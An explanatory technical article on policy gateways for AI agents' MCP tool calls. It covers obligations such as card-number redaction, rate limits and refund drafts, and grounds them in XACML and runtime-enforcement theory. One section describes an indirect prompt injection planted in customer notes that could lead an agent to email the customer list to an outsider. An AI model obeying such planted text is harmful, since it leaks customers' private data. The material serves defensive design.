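# Obligations on AI tool calls: redaction, rate limits and downgrades enforced at a gateway

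## Tool calls, gateways and policy decisions

An AI agent is software in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary programs carry them out. The model only writes text. To look up an order or send a message, it writes a structured request, a *tool call*, that names an outside function, or tool, and supplies the arguments. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the model's context, the text it uses to produce its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a study that found 177,436 such tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act on outside systems.

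An organisation that runs agents can put a *gateway* between them and their tools. A gateway is a proxy through which calls and results pass, and where the organisation enforces its policy. The simplest kind either allows a call or blocks it. Others can allow a call but require an action, such as removing card numbers from the result before the agent receives it. In access-control theory, an action that must be carried out as part of enforcing a decision is called an *obligation*.

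### One call and its result

Suppose a shop runs a support agent with three tools. `list_customers` reads a table of 6,000 customer records, each with a name, an email address, a card number and free-text notes. `issue_refund` pays money back, and `send_email` writes to any address. Someone in Leeds has complained about a damaged parcel without giving an order number, so the model asks for customers in that city:

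```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_customers",
    "arguments": { "city": "Leeds", "limit": 2 }
  }
}
```

The tool returns:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "{\"customers\": [ ... ]}" }
    ],
    "structuredContent": {
      "customers": [
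        {
          "name": "Ana Ruiz",
          "email": "ana.ruiz@example.com",
          "card_number": "4111 1111 1111 1111",
          "notes": "Parcel arrived damaged. Wants a refund."
        },
        {
          "name": "Tom Birch",
          "email": "tom.birch@example.com",
          "card_number": "4012 8888 8888 1881",
          "notes": "Rang to say use 5555 5555 5555 4444 from now on."
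        }
      ]
    },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

Both messages follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), with some required metadata omitted for brevity. The `id` ties the result to its request. `structuredContent` holds the records as named fields, and `content` repeats them as text (shortened here). Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, recommends this duplication to support older software. A card number can therefore appear in both places. Tom Birch's notes contain another number in the middle of a sentence, where no field name marks it. When a call fails, the tool can return a result in the same format, with `isError` set to true and an explanation. The client software should pass the explanation to the model so that the model can correct the arguments and try again.

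### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol through which agents find and call tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), and the protocol's blog records its donation to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. A *server* offers tools. A *client* inside the AI application requests the server's list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments, and sends the model's calls to the server.

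The current revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is dated 28 July 2026. A roadmap updated in November 2026 lists the next release for 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Developers download the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). That figure shows wide use, but automated builds probably account for many of the downloads, and it does not measure the number of working agents.

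The July revision requires every HTTP request to carry the method and the tool's name in its headers, so a gateway can now route, authorise or meter a call without parsing the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Results stay in the body, and so do arguments, although a server's developer can mark some arguments for copying into a header. A gateway that removes card numbers therefore still has to read and rewrite the JSON. The revision also dropped protocol-level sessions. Each request now stands alone and any copy of the server can answer it, so a gateway that limits an agent's calls over time has to keep its own count.

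The specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs, but it sets no figures. A shop that connects its agent to a supplier's server therefore gets whatever limits the supplier chose, and can add its own at a gateway.

### The two crossings

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a gateway design in detail in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They work at Redpanda Data, which runs a production version, and have released a simpler prototype. Their design starts from the fact that every exchange crosses the gateway twice, first as a proposed call and then as a result.

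When a tool call reaches the gateway, the gateway has the tool's name and arguments, and the tool has not yet run. The gateway can refuse the call, change an argument or delay the call. A call to `issue_refund` has to be checked at this stage, because the money has moved by the time a result comes back. When a result does come back, the gateway has all of it before the model reads any. Only a check on the result can catch the card number in Tom Birch's notes, because the request for Leeds customers does not show that the notes contain one. That check has to happen before the model reads the result, because the gateway cannot remove a value from the model's context.

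Some calls need more than one round trip. A server can respond by requesting further input, such as a confirmation from the user, and the client then repeats the call with that input attached. The gateway has to check each repeat as a new request.

The gateway also needs to know which agent is calling. Millstone and colleagues have the platform that runs the agent supply this identity separately from the call's arguments, because an agent that could state its own identity could claim one with a laxer policy. The client name in MCP's request metadata would be a poor substitute because the client software writes it.

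### Credential reach and task scope

A credential is the key or token that a program presents to a service to gain access. It limits what an agent can do, but often allows far more than the job requires. Millstone and colleagues describe an agent that is told to summarise the issues in one engineering project but uses a credential that can read many projects. If the agent reads a second project, the service receives a valid request, and only the organisation knows that the assignment did not include that project.

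Human staff also often hold credentials that are too broad, but a person usually opens records one at a time through an interface and chooses what to copy elsewhere. An agent can read every record its credentials allow and put the text straight into its context. Surapani and colleagues distinguish *authentication*, which establishes who is calling, from *authorisation*, which determines whether that caller may take a particular action. An agent can hold a valid token even when no person has delegated to it the authority to make a particular request.

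One alternative is to issue narrower credentials. OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access between services, lets a service limit a token to certain scopes, and later extensions can describe the permitted action in more detail. Millstone and colleagues accept that these mechanisms help where the service that issues tokens knows the assignment and every system behind it can enforce the restriction. They also accept that credentials tied to a single assignment would shrink the problem. Some of it would remain, because a token that opens Ana Ruiz's record will usually expose her card number too, and a token that allows a refund of 20 dollars ordinarily also allows one of 2,000.

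### Prompt injection, and why the check sits outside the model

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text that a language model follows as an instruction. In the indirect form, the text reaches the model through data that the agent reads. For example, a customer of the shop could write in a complaint form that staff must email the full customer list to an outside auditor. The shop copies the complaint into the customer's notes. When `list_customers` next returns that record, the complaint enters the same context as the shop's own instructions. The model may then act on it by calling `send_email`, and every call in the sequence carries a valid credential.

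Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorisation, a variant of the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. On that view, a defence can examine the action that the agent proposes without having to recognise the malicious sentence that prompted it. Millstone and colleagues apply similar reasoning to what others call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside. The support agent has all three. A policy that removes or restricts one of them breaks the attack path, even if nobody detects the attack.

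The path can also cause harm without an attacker. An agent that reads a card number in one tool's result may put it in an email because it seemed useful for the task.

If the shop's prompt told the model never to disclose card numbers, the same model that reads the planted text would have to enforce that rule, so a successful injection could override it. Millstone and colleagues cite evaluations in which a model's refusal in words did not reliably predict whether it would refrain from making the forbidden tool call. They also cite some theoretical limits on detecting attacks, but note that none of these proves any particular attack undetectable. Training and prompt rules may make bad calls rarer, but a limit that has to hold on every call belongs in code that the agent cannot rewrite.

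Because the check sits outside the model, the gateway can use only the call, the result and whatever other facts it can look up. It can stop a refund that is too large, but it has little basis for judging whether a small one was deserved, and it cannot control what the agent writes in its final answer to the user.

### Decision point and enforcement point

One component, the *decision point*, evaluates the policy and returns a decision. Another, the *enforcement point*, applies that decision to the call. These are standard terms in XACML, a policy language from the standards body OASIS, where they are abbreviated to PDP and PEP. An early OASIS draft defines an authorisation decision as the result of evaluating policy, which the PDP returns to the PEP, and the OASIS draft of XACML 4.0 keeps both terms.

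For tool calls, the gateway is the enforcement point. Say the support agent calls `list_customers` and asks for 500 records. The gateway pauses the call and sends the decision point the agent's identity, the tool and the arguments. The decision point checks these against the policy and returns a decision, which has no effect until the gateway acts on it. The gateway must forward, alter or block the call, and then handle any result as the decision requires. A call can therefore be handled wrongly because the policy is mistaken or because the gateway doesn't enforce it correctly.

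Both components depend on principles much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". This principle is now usually called *default deny*, and a gateway that follows it blocks any call that no rule permits. If the shop's software supplier adds a `delete_customer` tool next month, the agent cannot use it until someone writes a rule permitting it. Default deny also makes mistakes easier to find, because somebody complains when a missing permission blocks a call, whereas a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until the damage is done. A gateway that *fails closed* applies the same caution to breakdowns, blocking the call when it cannot establish the agent's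 identity or load the policy.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* also lists *complete mediation*, the requirement that the system check that every access to every object is authorized. For a gateway, this means that every relevant call and every result must pass through it. If the agent can also reach the customer database from a command line, the gateway's rules don't apply to that access. As Millstone and colleagues point out, hiding a tool from the agent's list is no substitute, because the tool may still respond when the agent calls it.

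A less obvious gap of this kind in MCP is that a tool may return a link to a file instead of the data, and the client can then fetch the file with a resource request rather than a tool call. A gateway that inspects only tool calls would let through both a link to the full customer table and the table itself. Millstone and colleagues list MCP's resource requests and streamed responses among the paths that need separate mediation and that their tests did not cover. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues for enforcement beyond the gateway, including controls on how tools execute and on outbound connections.

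### The support agent's terms

The shop's policy permits all three tools, on these terms:

- A call to `list_customers` returns at most 50 records.
- The gateway removes card numbers from results and masks email addresses.
- The agent may make 12 calls a minute, with a burst of 10.
- The agent may read 200 customer records a day.
- The gateway saves any refund above 100 dollars as a draft instead of paying it.

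The call for two customers in Leeds is within every limit, so the gateway allows it, removes the two `card_number` values from the result and masks both email addresses. It may also catch the number in Tom Birch's notes, depending on how it searches free text. The only term that applies to `send_email` is the call rate, so if a planted instruction gets the agent to write to an outside address, the shop is protected mostly by how little the agent has been able to read.

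## What an obligation adds to allow and deny

A decision that can carry terms has two parts, an *effect* and a set of *obligations*. The effect is permit or deny, and the enforcement point must carry out, or *discharge*, each obligation. If the decision is a pair (*e*, *O*), the gateway has a valid permit only when

*e* = permit, and it discharges every obligation *o* in *O*.

If *O* is empty, the decision is a plain allow. If *O* has three members and the gateway can discharge only two, it must treat the call as refused. XACML has the same rule. A denial can also carry obligations, such as alerting the security team, but discharging them does not turn the denial into a permit.

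### One call under three decisions

The support agent calls `list_customers` for two customers in Leeds. If the gateway denies the call, it doesn't forward it to the tool, so the agent receives an error and cannot find the customer with the damaged parcel. If the gateway allows the call without obligations, both full records enter the model's context, including all three card numbers.

Under an allow with obligations, the decision point could return something like this:

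```json
{
  "effect": "permit",
  "obligations": [
    { "do": "remove_field", "field": "card_number" },
    { "do": "mask_field", "field": "email" },
    { "do": "add_to_count", "count": "records_read_today" }
  ]
}
```

The gateway forwards the call, waits for the result, edits it, adds two to the day's count and passes on the rest:

```json
{
  "customers": [
    {
      "name": "Ana Ruiz",
      "email": "a***@example.com",
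      "notes": "Parcel arrived damaged. Wants a refund."
    },
    {
      "name": "Tom Birch",
      "email": "t***@example.com",
      "notes": "Rang to say use 5555 5555 5555 4444 from now on."
    }
  ]
}
```

The agent can now deal with Ana Ruiz's complaint. It can also read the number in Tom Birch's notes, because none of the three obligations covers free text. The gateway did everything the decision required, so the fault lies with the policy author, who required too little. The gateway would have been at fault if it had edited the named fields but left the text copy of the records unchanged.

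Millstone and colleagues argue for this middle outcome with a similar case, a record whose description contains a secret. Withholding the whole record protects the secret but may also withhold the useful answer. Their decision is therefore a *policy plan*, which contains a gate result, the request as the backend will receive it, and instructions for handling the response. The decision point sets those instructions before the tool runs, so before anyone has seen the data they will apply to.

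### Conditions, promises and advice

A *condition* is a test that the decision point makes before it returns a decision. If the shop allows refunds only in business hours, the decision point checks the time and returns permit or deny, and the gateway has nothing further to do.

Requesters can act to meet some conditions. Bettini, Jajodia and colleagues (2002), in *Provisions and Obligations in Policy Management and Security Applications*, call these *provisions*, which are conditions to satisfy or actions to perform before the decision. Their obligations come after it. On a loan website, registration is a provision, because a visitor who has not registered can do so and then apply. Repaying the loan on schedule once the lender approves it is an obligation. If a provision is unmet, the system can reply with what is missing instead of refusing the request. One of their example rules, for a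 site where companies negotiate contracts, has both. A manager who can read a contract may modify it if he has registered at a higher level of authentication and the supplier has received notice. He must then sign within five days if the other side accepts the changes.

These obligations are promises, so the decision requires only that the borrower accept the repayment schedule. The system then monitors the payments, and if he defaults, it can lower his trust rating, replace the obligation with a costlier one or inform the authorities. Hilty, Basin and Pretschner point out in *On Obligations* that, in general, nobody can guarantee when access is granted that the parties will keep their commitments. Some breaches, such as redistributing data despite a promise not to, may not even be observable.

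Redaction at a gateway avoids that difficulty because the gateway redacts the result itself and can withhold it until the redaction is finished. But the stricter definition covers fewer requirements. A gateway can remove a card number from a result, but it cannot make the agent's operator delete a customer's name after thirty days, so compliance with such a rule depends on the operator.

Bettini and colleagues also let several rules support the same permission, each with its own requirements. In their example, a manager wants to change the terms of a contract he issued. One chain of rules would require the higher registration, notice to the supplier and a signature within five days, while another requires only ordinary registration. The system assigns each requirement a numerical weight and offers the manager the set with the lower total. That suits a website that wants customers to finish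 what they started, but it would be a poor rule for a gateway, because an agent that matched two rules could take the one without redaction.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a prototype that holds AI agents to promises of this sort. A policy can permit an agent to install software and oblige it to notify the chief information security officer. The middleware lets the installation run and appends the text of the obligation to the tool's result, for the agent to act on. A separate component registers a deadline and escalates if the agent misses it. By then the software is installed, and timely notice has depended on a model following an instruction in its context. A gateway that sent the notice itself before returning the result would meet the stricter definition.

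Joshi and colleagues note that Rego and Cedar, two policy languages used in production systems, have no construct for obligations. The prototype from Millstone and colleagues, for example, uses Cedar for the permit-or-forbid rules and specifies the transformations in annotations around them. The terminology can also mislead, since AgenticRei's policy language uses the name `provision` for the construct that attaches an obligation to a permission.

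A *narrower permission* changes which calls are allowed. If the shop permits `list_customers` only with a limit of 50 or less, a call for 500 records fails. With an obligation to cap the limit at 50, the same call succeeds and returns 50 records.

*Advice* is supplementary information that the enforcement point may ignore. If the permit for the Leeds call came with advice to log it in more detail, the permit would still stand if the gateway ignored that advice.

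Some duties arise without a request. Merhout and Inclezan (2026) use a policy language in which circumstances trigger an obligation in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*. In one of their examples, a self-driving car must stop at an intersection if pedestrians are crossing. The shop might similarly have to delete complaints after two years, whether or not any agent asks for them. A gateway that acts only when a call arrives is the wrong place to enforce such a duty.

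Millstone and colleagues add *hold* as a third outcome at the gate, alongside permit and deny. A held call waits while someone outside the agent decides whether to permit it, and the agent sees only that the call is pending. If that person approves a held call to `list_customers`, the gateway still has to remove the card numbers.

### Usage control

Promises to repay and duties to delete concern what happens after access. Much of a tool call's treatment happens during the call, a period covered by usage control, a branch of access-control theory. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) bases each decision on authorisations, obligations and conditions. Authorisations compare the requester's attributes with the object's. Obligations are tasks someone has to perform, and conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or system load. Each can apply before use begins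 or while it continues.

A *pre-obligation* has three elements: who must act, on what, and how. A typical one is that the user must agree to a licence. For a subject *s* who asks for right *r* on object *o*, the model selects the pre-obligations that apply and requires

allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ every selected pre-obligation is fulfilled.

The arrow makes fulfilment necessary but not sufficient for access, so other rules can still deny it. An *ongoing obligation* must stay fulfilled during use. In Park and Sandhu's example, a user must keep an advertisement window open, and the system revokes access if he closes it.

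Park and Sandhu's pre-obligation is close to what Bettini and colleagues call a provision. Park and Sandhu's model excludes duties that exist regardless of any request, as well as tasks that affect only future requests, such as filing a monthly report to keep a library subscription.

A party other than the one requesting access can fulfil an obligation. For example, a child who wants to join a web community may need a parent's agreement. A gateway can play the same role as the parent. If the access is the model reading a customer record, removing the card number is a pre-obligation that the gateway fulfils, even though the tool has already run.

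Attributes can change as a result of use, as when a prepaid balance falls with each purchase. This part of the model is the most relevant to limits. The update can happen before, during or after use. Combining the decision factors, their timing and the useful kinds of update gives sixteen basic models. This flexibility makes a system harder to specify. *Specifying a Usage Control System* finds the XACML standard sufficient for specifying ordinary attribute-based policies, but identifies open challenges in continuous control, obligations and concurrency once attributes can change during use.

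### Could finer rules and a retry replace obligations?

A sceptic could accept all these definitions and still think obligations unnecessary. The argument runs as follows:

1. For every call that an obligation would modify, there is another call that the policy would accept as it stands.
2. A rule can describe the acceptable calls exactly, so the decision point can allow those and deny the rest.
3. The agent can learn from a denial what it has to change.
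4. The agent makes the change and calls again.
5. Nothing that the decision depends on changes in the meantime.

If all of this is true, the acceptable call runs either way, and a gateway that can only allow or deny gets the same results with simpler code.

The Open Agent Passport comes close to such a design. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes it as an open specification in which a hook in the agent's software intercepts each call before it runs. The possible decisions are allow, deny and escalate, though the reference implementation does not yet include escalation. A refund policy, for example, compares the amount with a limit in the agent's signed passport. If the amount exceeds the limit, the agent's software receives a denial with the code `oap.limit_exceeded` and a plain-language explanation.

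When an argument limit is known in advance, the sceptic is largely right that a refusal can replace a rewrite. The gateway refuses the support agent's request for 500 customers and gives the maximum as 50, so the agent requests 50. The database receives the same request as it would after a rewrite. Refusal even has an advantage, because the agent has been told that the list is partial. After a silent rewrite, the model might treat the 50 customers as the full list.

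The retry does require another model step, and two of the premises can fail. In Millstone and colleagues' design, the agent receives only an opaque failure, without policy names or internal reasons, so it would have to guess what to change. The assumption that nothing changes before the retry can also be wrong. Bettini and colleagues describe a site that accepts transactions from registered users on business days. A visitor who asks on a business day, registers as instructed and asks again after the business day has ended is refused a second time. Bettini and colleagues suggest that the first answer include the conditions that must still be true later.

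The argument fails for a secret that appears only in the result, such as the card number in Tom Birch's notes, because no rule about the call's arguments can cover it. The shop could deny every call that returns notes, but the agent would never learn about the damaged parcel. The gateway could also let the tool run, inspect the result and refuse to pass it on, leaving the agent to ask for something narrower. But `list_customers` has no argument that means "notes without card numbers", so the agent could only leave Tom Birch out.

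Refusing a result is worse when the tool call has side effects. Suppose `issue_refund` returned a receipt with a full card number and the gateway withheld the receipt. The money would already have moved, and an agent that assumed the refund had failed and tried again could pay the customer twice.

The sceptic's best reply, improving the tool, works for a named field. If the tool had an argument that selects fields, the agent could ask for records without `card_number`, and a rule could require the agent to do so. For free text, the server would have to search the notes and replace what it found, which would only move the redaction to another program. Uchibeke acknowledges that his own design is limited because it "evaluates actions, not content".

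A rate limit divides the argument in two. When the support agent exceeds 12 calls a minute, the gateway refuses a call that it would have accepted a little later. The refusal is a deny that depends on stored state, and waiting before trying again is the right response, so finer rules and a retry cover it. They do not cover the counting. Park and Sandhu's example of pay-per-use access puts the test and the update on separate lines:

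allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ credit(*s*) ≥ value(*o*, *r*)

preUpdate: credit(*s*) = credit(*s*) − value(*o*, *r*)

Without the second line, a customer with ten dollars of credit could keep buying ten-dollar books forever. Park and Sandhu class this line as an attribute update and reserve the word "obligation" for tasks like agreeing to a licence. If a permit is valid only when the gateway carries out the actions attached to it, the update is also an obligation, because a gateway can't enforce a limit on calls it doesn't record. On this reading, a rate limit includes both a condition for allowing the call and an obligation to count it.

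A designer can avoid the obligation by having the decision point update its own count each time it evaluates a call. Evaluation then has side effects, and a call that the gateway later blocks for another reason still uses up part of the allowance. The Open Agent Passport shows the difficulty of not specifying which component keeps the count. Its example passport allows 60 calls a minute, but Uchibeke's proof that the same inputs always produce the same decision relies on rules that consult no external state, so some other component has to keep the count and supply it as an input.

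### What a monitor can enforce

The sceptic's question has a counterpart in the theory of runtime enforcement, which studies programs that watch other programs. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), analysed monitors that observe a program's steps and can do one thing, halt the program when its next step would break the policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*. A policy is a *property* if an observer can judge each execution, meaning each sequence of steps, without looking at any other. It is a safety property if every bad execution becomes irreparably bad at some finite point. For a set Γ of acceptable executions:

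σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ

Here σ[..*i*] stands for the first *i* steps of σ. The converse does not hold, since some safety properties have no such monitor.

Schneider's example policy forbids sending a message after reading a file. A two-state automaton can enforce it by allowing sends in the first state, moving to the second at the first file read, and rejecting any send after that. A shop could likewise forbid `send_email` after `list_customers`. That would stop an agent from emailing out a customer list it had just read, but it would also block every legitimate reply to a customer whose record the agent had looked up.

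Rate limits belong to the same class, because once an agent has made too many calls in a minute, nothing it does later can undo the violation. In Schneider's automaton, the count is part of the state, and the automaton updates it as it reads each step. A gateway that divides the work between a decision point and an enforcement point does not update the count automatically, so some component must be assigned to do it.

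A monitor that can only halt a program is too restrictive for a policy that requires something to happen. Suppose every refund must be followed by a ledger entry before the next refund. An execution that ends just after a refund violates this policy, so the monitor has to stop the program before the refund, even if a ledger entry would have come next. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied a more powerful monitor, the *edit automaton*, which reads the program's actions and outputs an edited sequence. It can suppress an action, insert one or end the program. It can therefore insert the missing ledger entry, or hold the refund until the program supplies the entry and then release both.

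Enforcement in this theory requires *soundness*, which means that whatever the monitor lets out satisfies the policy, and *transparency*, which means that the monitor leaves an already acceptable execution unchanged. Transparency rules out the trivial solution of suppressing everything. Under these requirements and some technical conditions, edit automata can enforce the *renewal properties*, which include every safety property and some others. An infinite execution satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The ledger policy is a renewal property because an endless run of refunds and entries satisfies it again after each entry. Theorems of this kind show that a suitable automaton exists, but not that the one a programmer has written is correct.

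Holding a refund until the next action arrives would not work at a gateway, because the agent is waiting for the result of `issue_refund` and may not write the ledger entry until it has one. Ligatti and Reddy (2010) built this constraint into *mandatory results automata*. Such an automaton sits between a program and the system that executes its actions. When the program requests an action, the automaton can pass it on, send different actions or send none, and it receives the result of each action it sends. It must then return a result to the program, which can differ from any it received, before it receives the program's next action.

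This changes which policies the automaton can enforce. It can enforce a policy only if, after every request or result that might arrive, it has some output that keeps the exchange acceptable. This rules out policies that require seeing the agent's next call before answering the current one. The automaton can enforce policies about results, including policies that relate what it received to what it sent on. For example, a policy can require the agent's copy of a record to equal the tool's copy without `card_number`.

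| What happens at the gateway | What the monitor does | Simplest model that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway ends the agent's session at a forbidden call | Halts the program | Halting monitor |
| The gateway blocks one call and the agent carries on | Suppresses an action | Edit automaton |
| The gateway saves a 150-dollar refund as a draft | Suppresses one action and inserts another | Edit automaton |
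| The gateway also tells the agent that the refund is only a draft | Substitutes an action and returns a matching result | Mandatory results automaton |
| The gateway removes card numbers from a record | Changes a result | Mandatory results automaton |

Schneider remarks in a footnote that replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one is "not materially different" from halting. That is right for keeping bad steps out of an execution, but the difference matters more when the program depends on the result a step returns. If the gateway saves a draft instead of paying a refund and the agent receives "refund paid", the agent will tell the customer something false. A formal model can describe this mistake only if it includes the results that steps return.

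The same distinction explains what redaction adds. "No card number reaches the agent" is a safety property, and a gateway could enforce it by shutting the agent down whenever a tool returned one. Redaction becomes necessary when the policy also requires the rest of the record to arrive. A halting monitor cannot enforce the stronger requirement that the agent learn nothing about the number, even indirectly. Schneider notes that information flow is not a property, because it depends on how values correlate across many possible executions. Millstone and colleagues likewise claim only that removing a field keeps its value out of one execution, not that the value had no influence on anything else the agent could observe.

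How much a monitor can enforce also depends on which events it controls. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's analysis by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, generalised this by ordering actions in a lattice of levels of control. A gateway has several such levels. It can stop a refund before it forwards the call, but afterwards it controls only what the agent reads about the refund. It cannot control time, so if a manager must review each draft refund within an hour, the gateway can send a reminder but cannot stop the deadline from passing.

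## How a decision carries its obligations, and what happens when one fails

The decision point and the gateway are often separate programs written by different people, so an obligation has to travel between them as data, and the gateway has to recognise it and carry it out. The gateway also needs a rule for when it can't. XACML, the OASIS policy language, has such a rule, and its committee argued about it on a public mailing list in 2002 and again in 2004.

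### An obligation in an XACML response

Under OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013), an author can attach an obligation to a single rule, to a policy made up of several rules, or to a set of policies. The author writes it as an *obligation expression*, which works as a template. When the decision point evaluates the policy, it fills in the template and returns the finished obligation with the decision. For the two customers in Leeds, the response might look like this, with namespaces and data types left out:

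```xml
<Response>
  <Result>
    <Decision>Permit</Decision>
    <Obligations>
      <Obligation ObligationId="shop:remove-field">
        <AttributeAssignment AttributeId="shop:field">card_number</AttributeAssignment>
      </Obligation>
    </Obligations>
    <AssociatedAdvice>
      <Advice AdviceId="shop:log-in-detail"/>
    </AssociatedAdvice>
  </Result>
</Response>
```

The obligation has a name and one argument. The advice has only a name, and the gateway may ignore it. The author's choice between the two therefore determines what happens after a failure. If the call should stop when the gateway can't write a detailed log entry, logging has to be an obligation.

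OASIS describes obligations as actions that must happen "either instead of, or in addition to" the actions a policy allows. "Instead of" is broad enough to include saving a refund as a draft. But OASIS defines no standard obligations, so the policy's authors and the enforcement point's developers must agree beforehand on what `shop:remove-field` means. Suppose the policy author assumes that it removes `card_number` at any depth in the result, but the gateway's programmer has handled only the top level. A card number inside a nested order record would still reach the agent, even though both the policy and the gateway follow the standard.

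The standard lets an enforcement point act on a permit with obligations only if "it understands and it can and will discharge those obligations". At a gateway, these tests fall at different times. The gateway can check whether it understands an obligation before it forwards the call, by looking the name up in a list. It can check partly in advance whether it is able to discharge the obligation, for example by testing that the masking service is running. Whether it will succeed becomes clear only when the result arrives, because a malformed record could crash the redaction code. A gateway that takes all this into account could work as follows, with each `refuse()` ending the procedure:

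```python
decision = ask_decision_point(agent, tool, arguments)

if decision.effect != "permit":
    refuse()
if any(o.name not in handlers for o in decision.obligations):
    refuse()                      # unknown obligation; the tool has not run

call = apply_to_call(decision.obligations, call)       # may also refuse
result = run_tool(call)
edited = apply_to_result(decision.obligations, result)

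if edited is None:                # redaction failed; the tool has run
    report_result_withheld()
else:
    release(edited)
```

In OASIS's description of the data flow, the enforcement point fulfils the obligations first and then permits access. The procedure above keeps that order if "access" means the agent reading the result. If the last step fails for `issue_refund`, the gateway must report that the refund went through and only the receipt is missing.

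### The dispute over "why deny?"

In October 2002, four months before OASIS approved the first version of XACML, members of the committee's mailing list discussed a draft rule that an enforcement point should deny access if it does not understand an obligation. Daniel Engovatov objected that some systems might combine decisions in a way that never produces a denial. He suggested that the standard only require enforcement points to recognise the problem, and let implementers choose the response. Bill Parducci replied that the rule concerned the enforcement point, which would deny access whatever the decision point had returned. Polar Humenn (2002), in *7.7 Obligations*, went further than Engovatov. He thought the document described only a language, which had to yield a consistent result for a given policy and input. He thought it should not dictate what an enforcement point did with that result,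 so the deny rule should be no more than guidance.

Engovatov then asked again, "why DENY?" He wrote that an enforcement point might control floodgates, where either a permit or a deny could drown a town. He saw a decision with an obligation as just another kind of decision, and thought XACML's job ended once the decision point had reached it.

His example shows that refusing a tool call is not always the cautious choice. Refusing a call to read customer records delays the agent's work. But if the agent calls a tool to lock a hacked account, and the gateway refuses because it cannot send the accompanying notice, the account stays open to the attacker.

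The argument resumed in April 2004 in a thread called *Obligations rear their ugly head*. Humenn's father had been in an operating room that weekend, and Humenn had hoped that the hospital did not use an XACML-compliant enforcement point. An example rule in the specification let a physician write to a patient's medical record provided that an email went to the patient. Humenn imagined the same kind of obligation on viewing an image. If the email system was down, he reasoned, the enforcement point could not fulfill the obligation and would withhold an X-ray or sonogram that the surgeon needed. No hospital had reported such a failure.

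Another participant answered that a network or power failure would also prevent the X-ray from being shown. He recalled that the committee meant to require the enforcement point to understand the obligation and be able to fulfill it, but deliberately left the timing open to allow for processes that finish much later. Under that reading, if the hospital words the obligation as "place an email to the patient in the outgoing queue", the enforcement point can fulfill it during an outage and show the X-ray at once.

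Humenn also worried that an administrator might add an obligation to a low-level policy without considering every enforcement point that might use the policy. His opponent replied that the same administrator could just as easily choose a combining method that never permits anything. Humenn rejected the comparison because an administrator can see the effect of a combining method in the policy itself, but cannot see how far up an obligation will be passed or whether the enforcement point that receives it will recognise it. Organisations that share one policy among several gateways have this problem whenever they upgrade some gateways before others.

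Later in *Obligations rear their ugly head*, Humenn's opponent conceded that "deny" was a loose word. In his example, an enforcement point receives the decision "permit, encrypt:3DES" but does not support 3DES, an encryption method. It refuses access, but the decision is still a permit, and the refusal is an error at the enforcement point. A gateway's logs should distinguish these errors from policy denials, because an operator who reads "denied by policy" will search the policy for a mistake when the actual fault is a missing handler.

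Humenn proposed a weaker definition, under which an enforcement point that receives a permit with an obligation *should* allow access and carry the obligation out. His opponent replied that "should" would make compliance optional, and data could then go out unencrypted without anyone knowing. For redaction, this reply seems decisive, because a card number that has entered a model's context cannot be taken back. Humenn's X-ray example is better evidence that some duties matter less than the access they accompany and should never have been obligations. Version 3.0 introduced advice, which lets policy authors specify such duties as ones the gateway may skip.

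### Base, deny-biased and permit-biased enforcement points

Version 3.0 allows more than one response to failure. OASIS defines three types of enforcement point, and an application has to behave as one of them. They differ in how they handle anything other than a clean permit or deny, such as "not applicable", which a decision point returns when no policy covers the request, or "indeterminate", which it returns when it could not complete the evaluation.

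| What the decision point returns | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit, and the enforcement point can discharge every obligation | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Permit, with an obligation it cannot discharge | May not permit | Denies | Permits |
| Deny, and it can discharge every obligation | Denies | Denies | Denies |
| Deny, with an obligation it cannot discharge | No outcome specified | Denies | Permits |
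| Not applicable or indeterminate | Undefined | Denies | Permits |

The deny-biased type follows the rule that Parducci defended. The permit-biased type denies access only when the decision is a deny and it can discharge the attached obligations, and "all other decisions" result in access. Read literally, that includes a permit whose obligations it cannot discharge. The background part of the specification says conforming enforcement points must deny access then, but OASIS marks that part as non-normative, so the detailed definitions prevail. In XACML, base and deny-biased enforcement points therefore allow access on a permit only if they can discharge its obligations, but a permit-biased gateway would pass the Leeds records to the agent with the card numbers in them.

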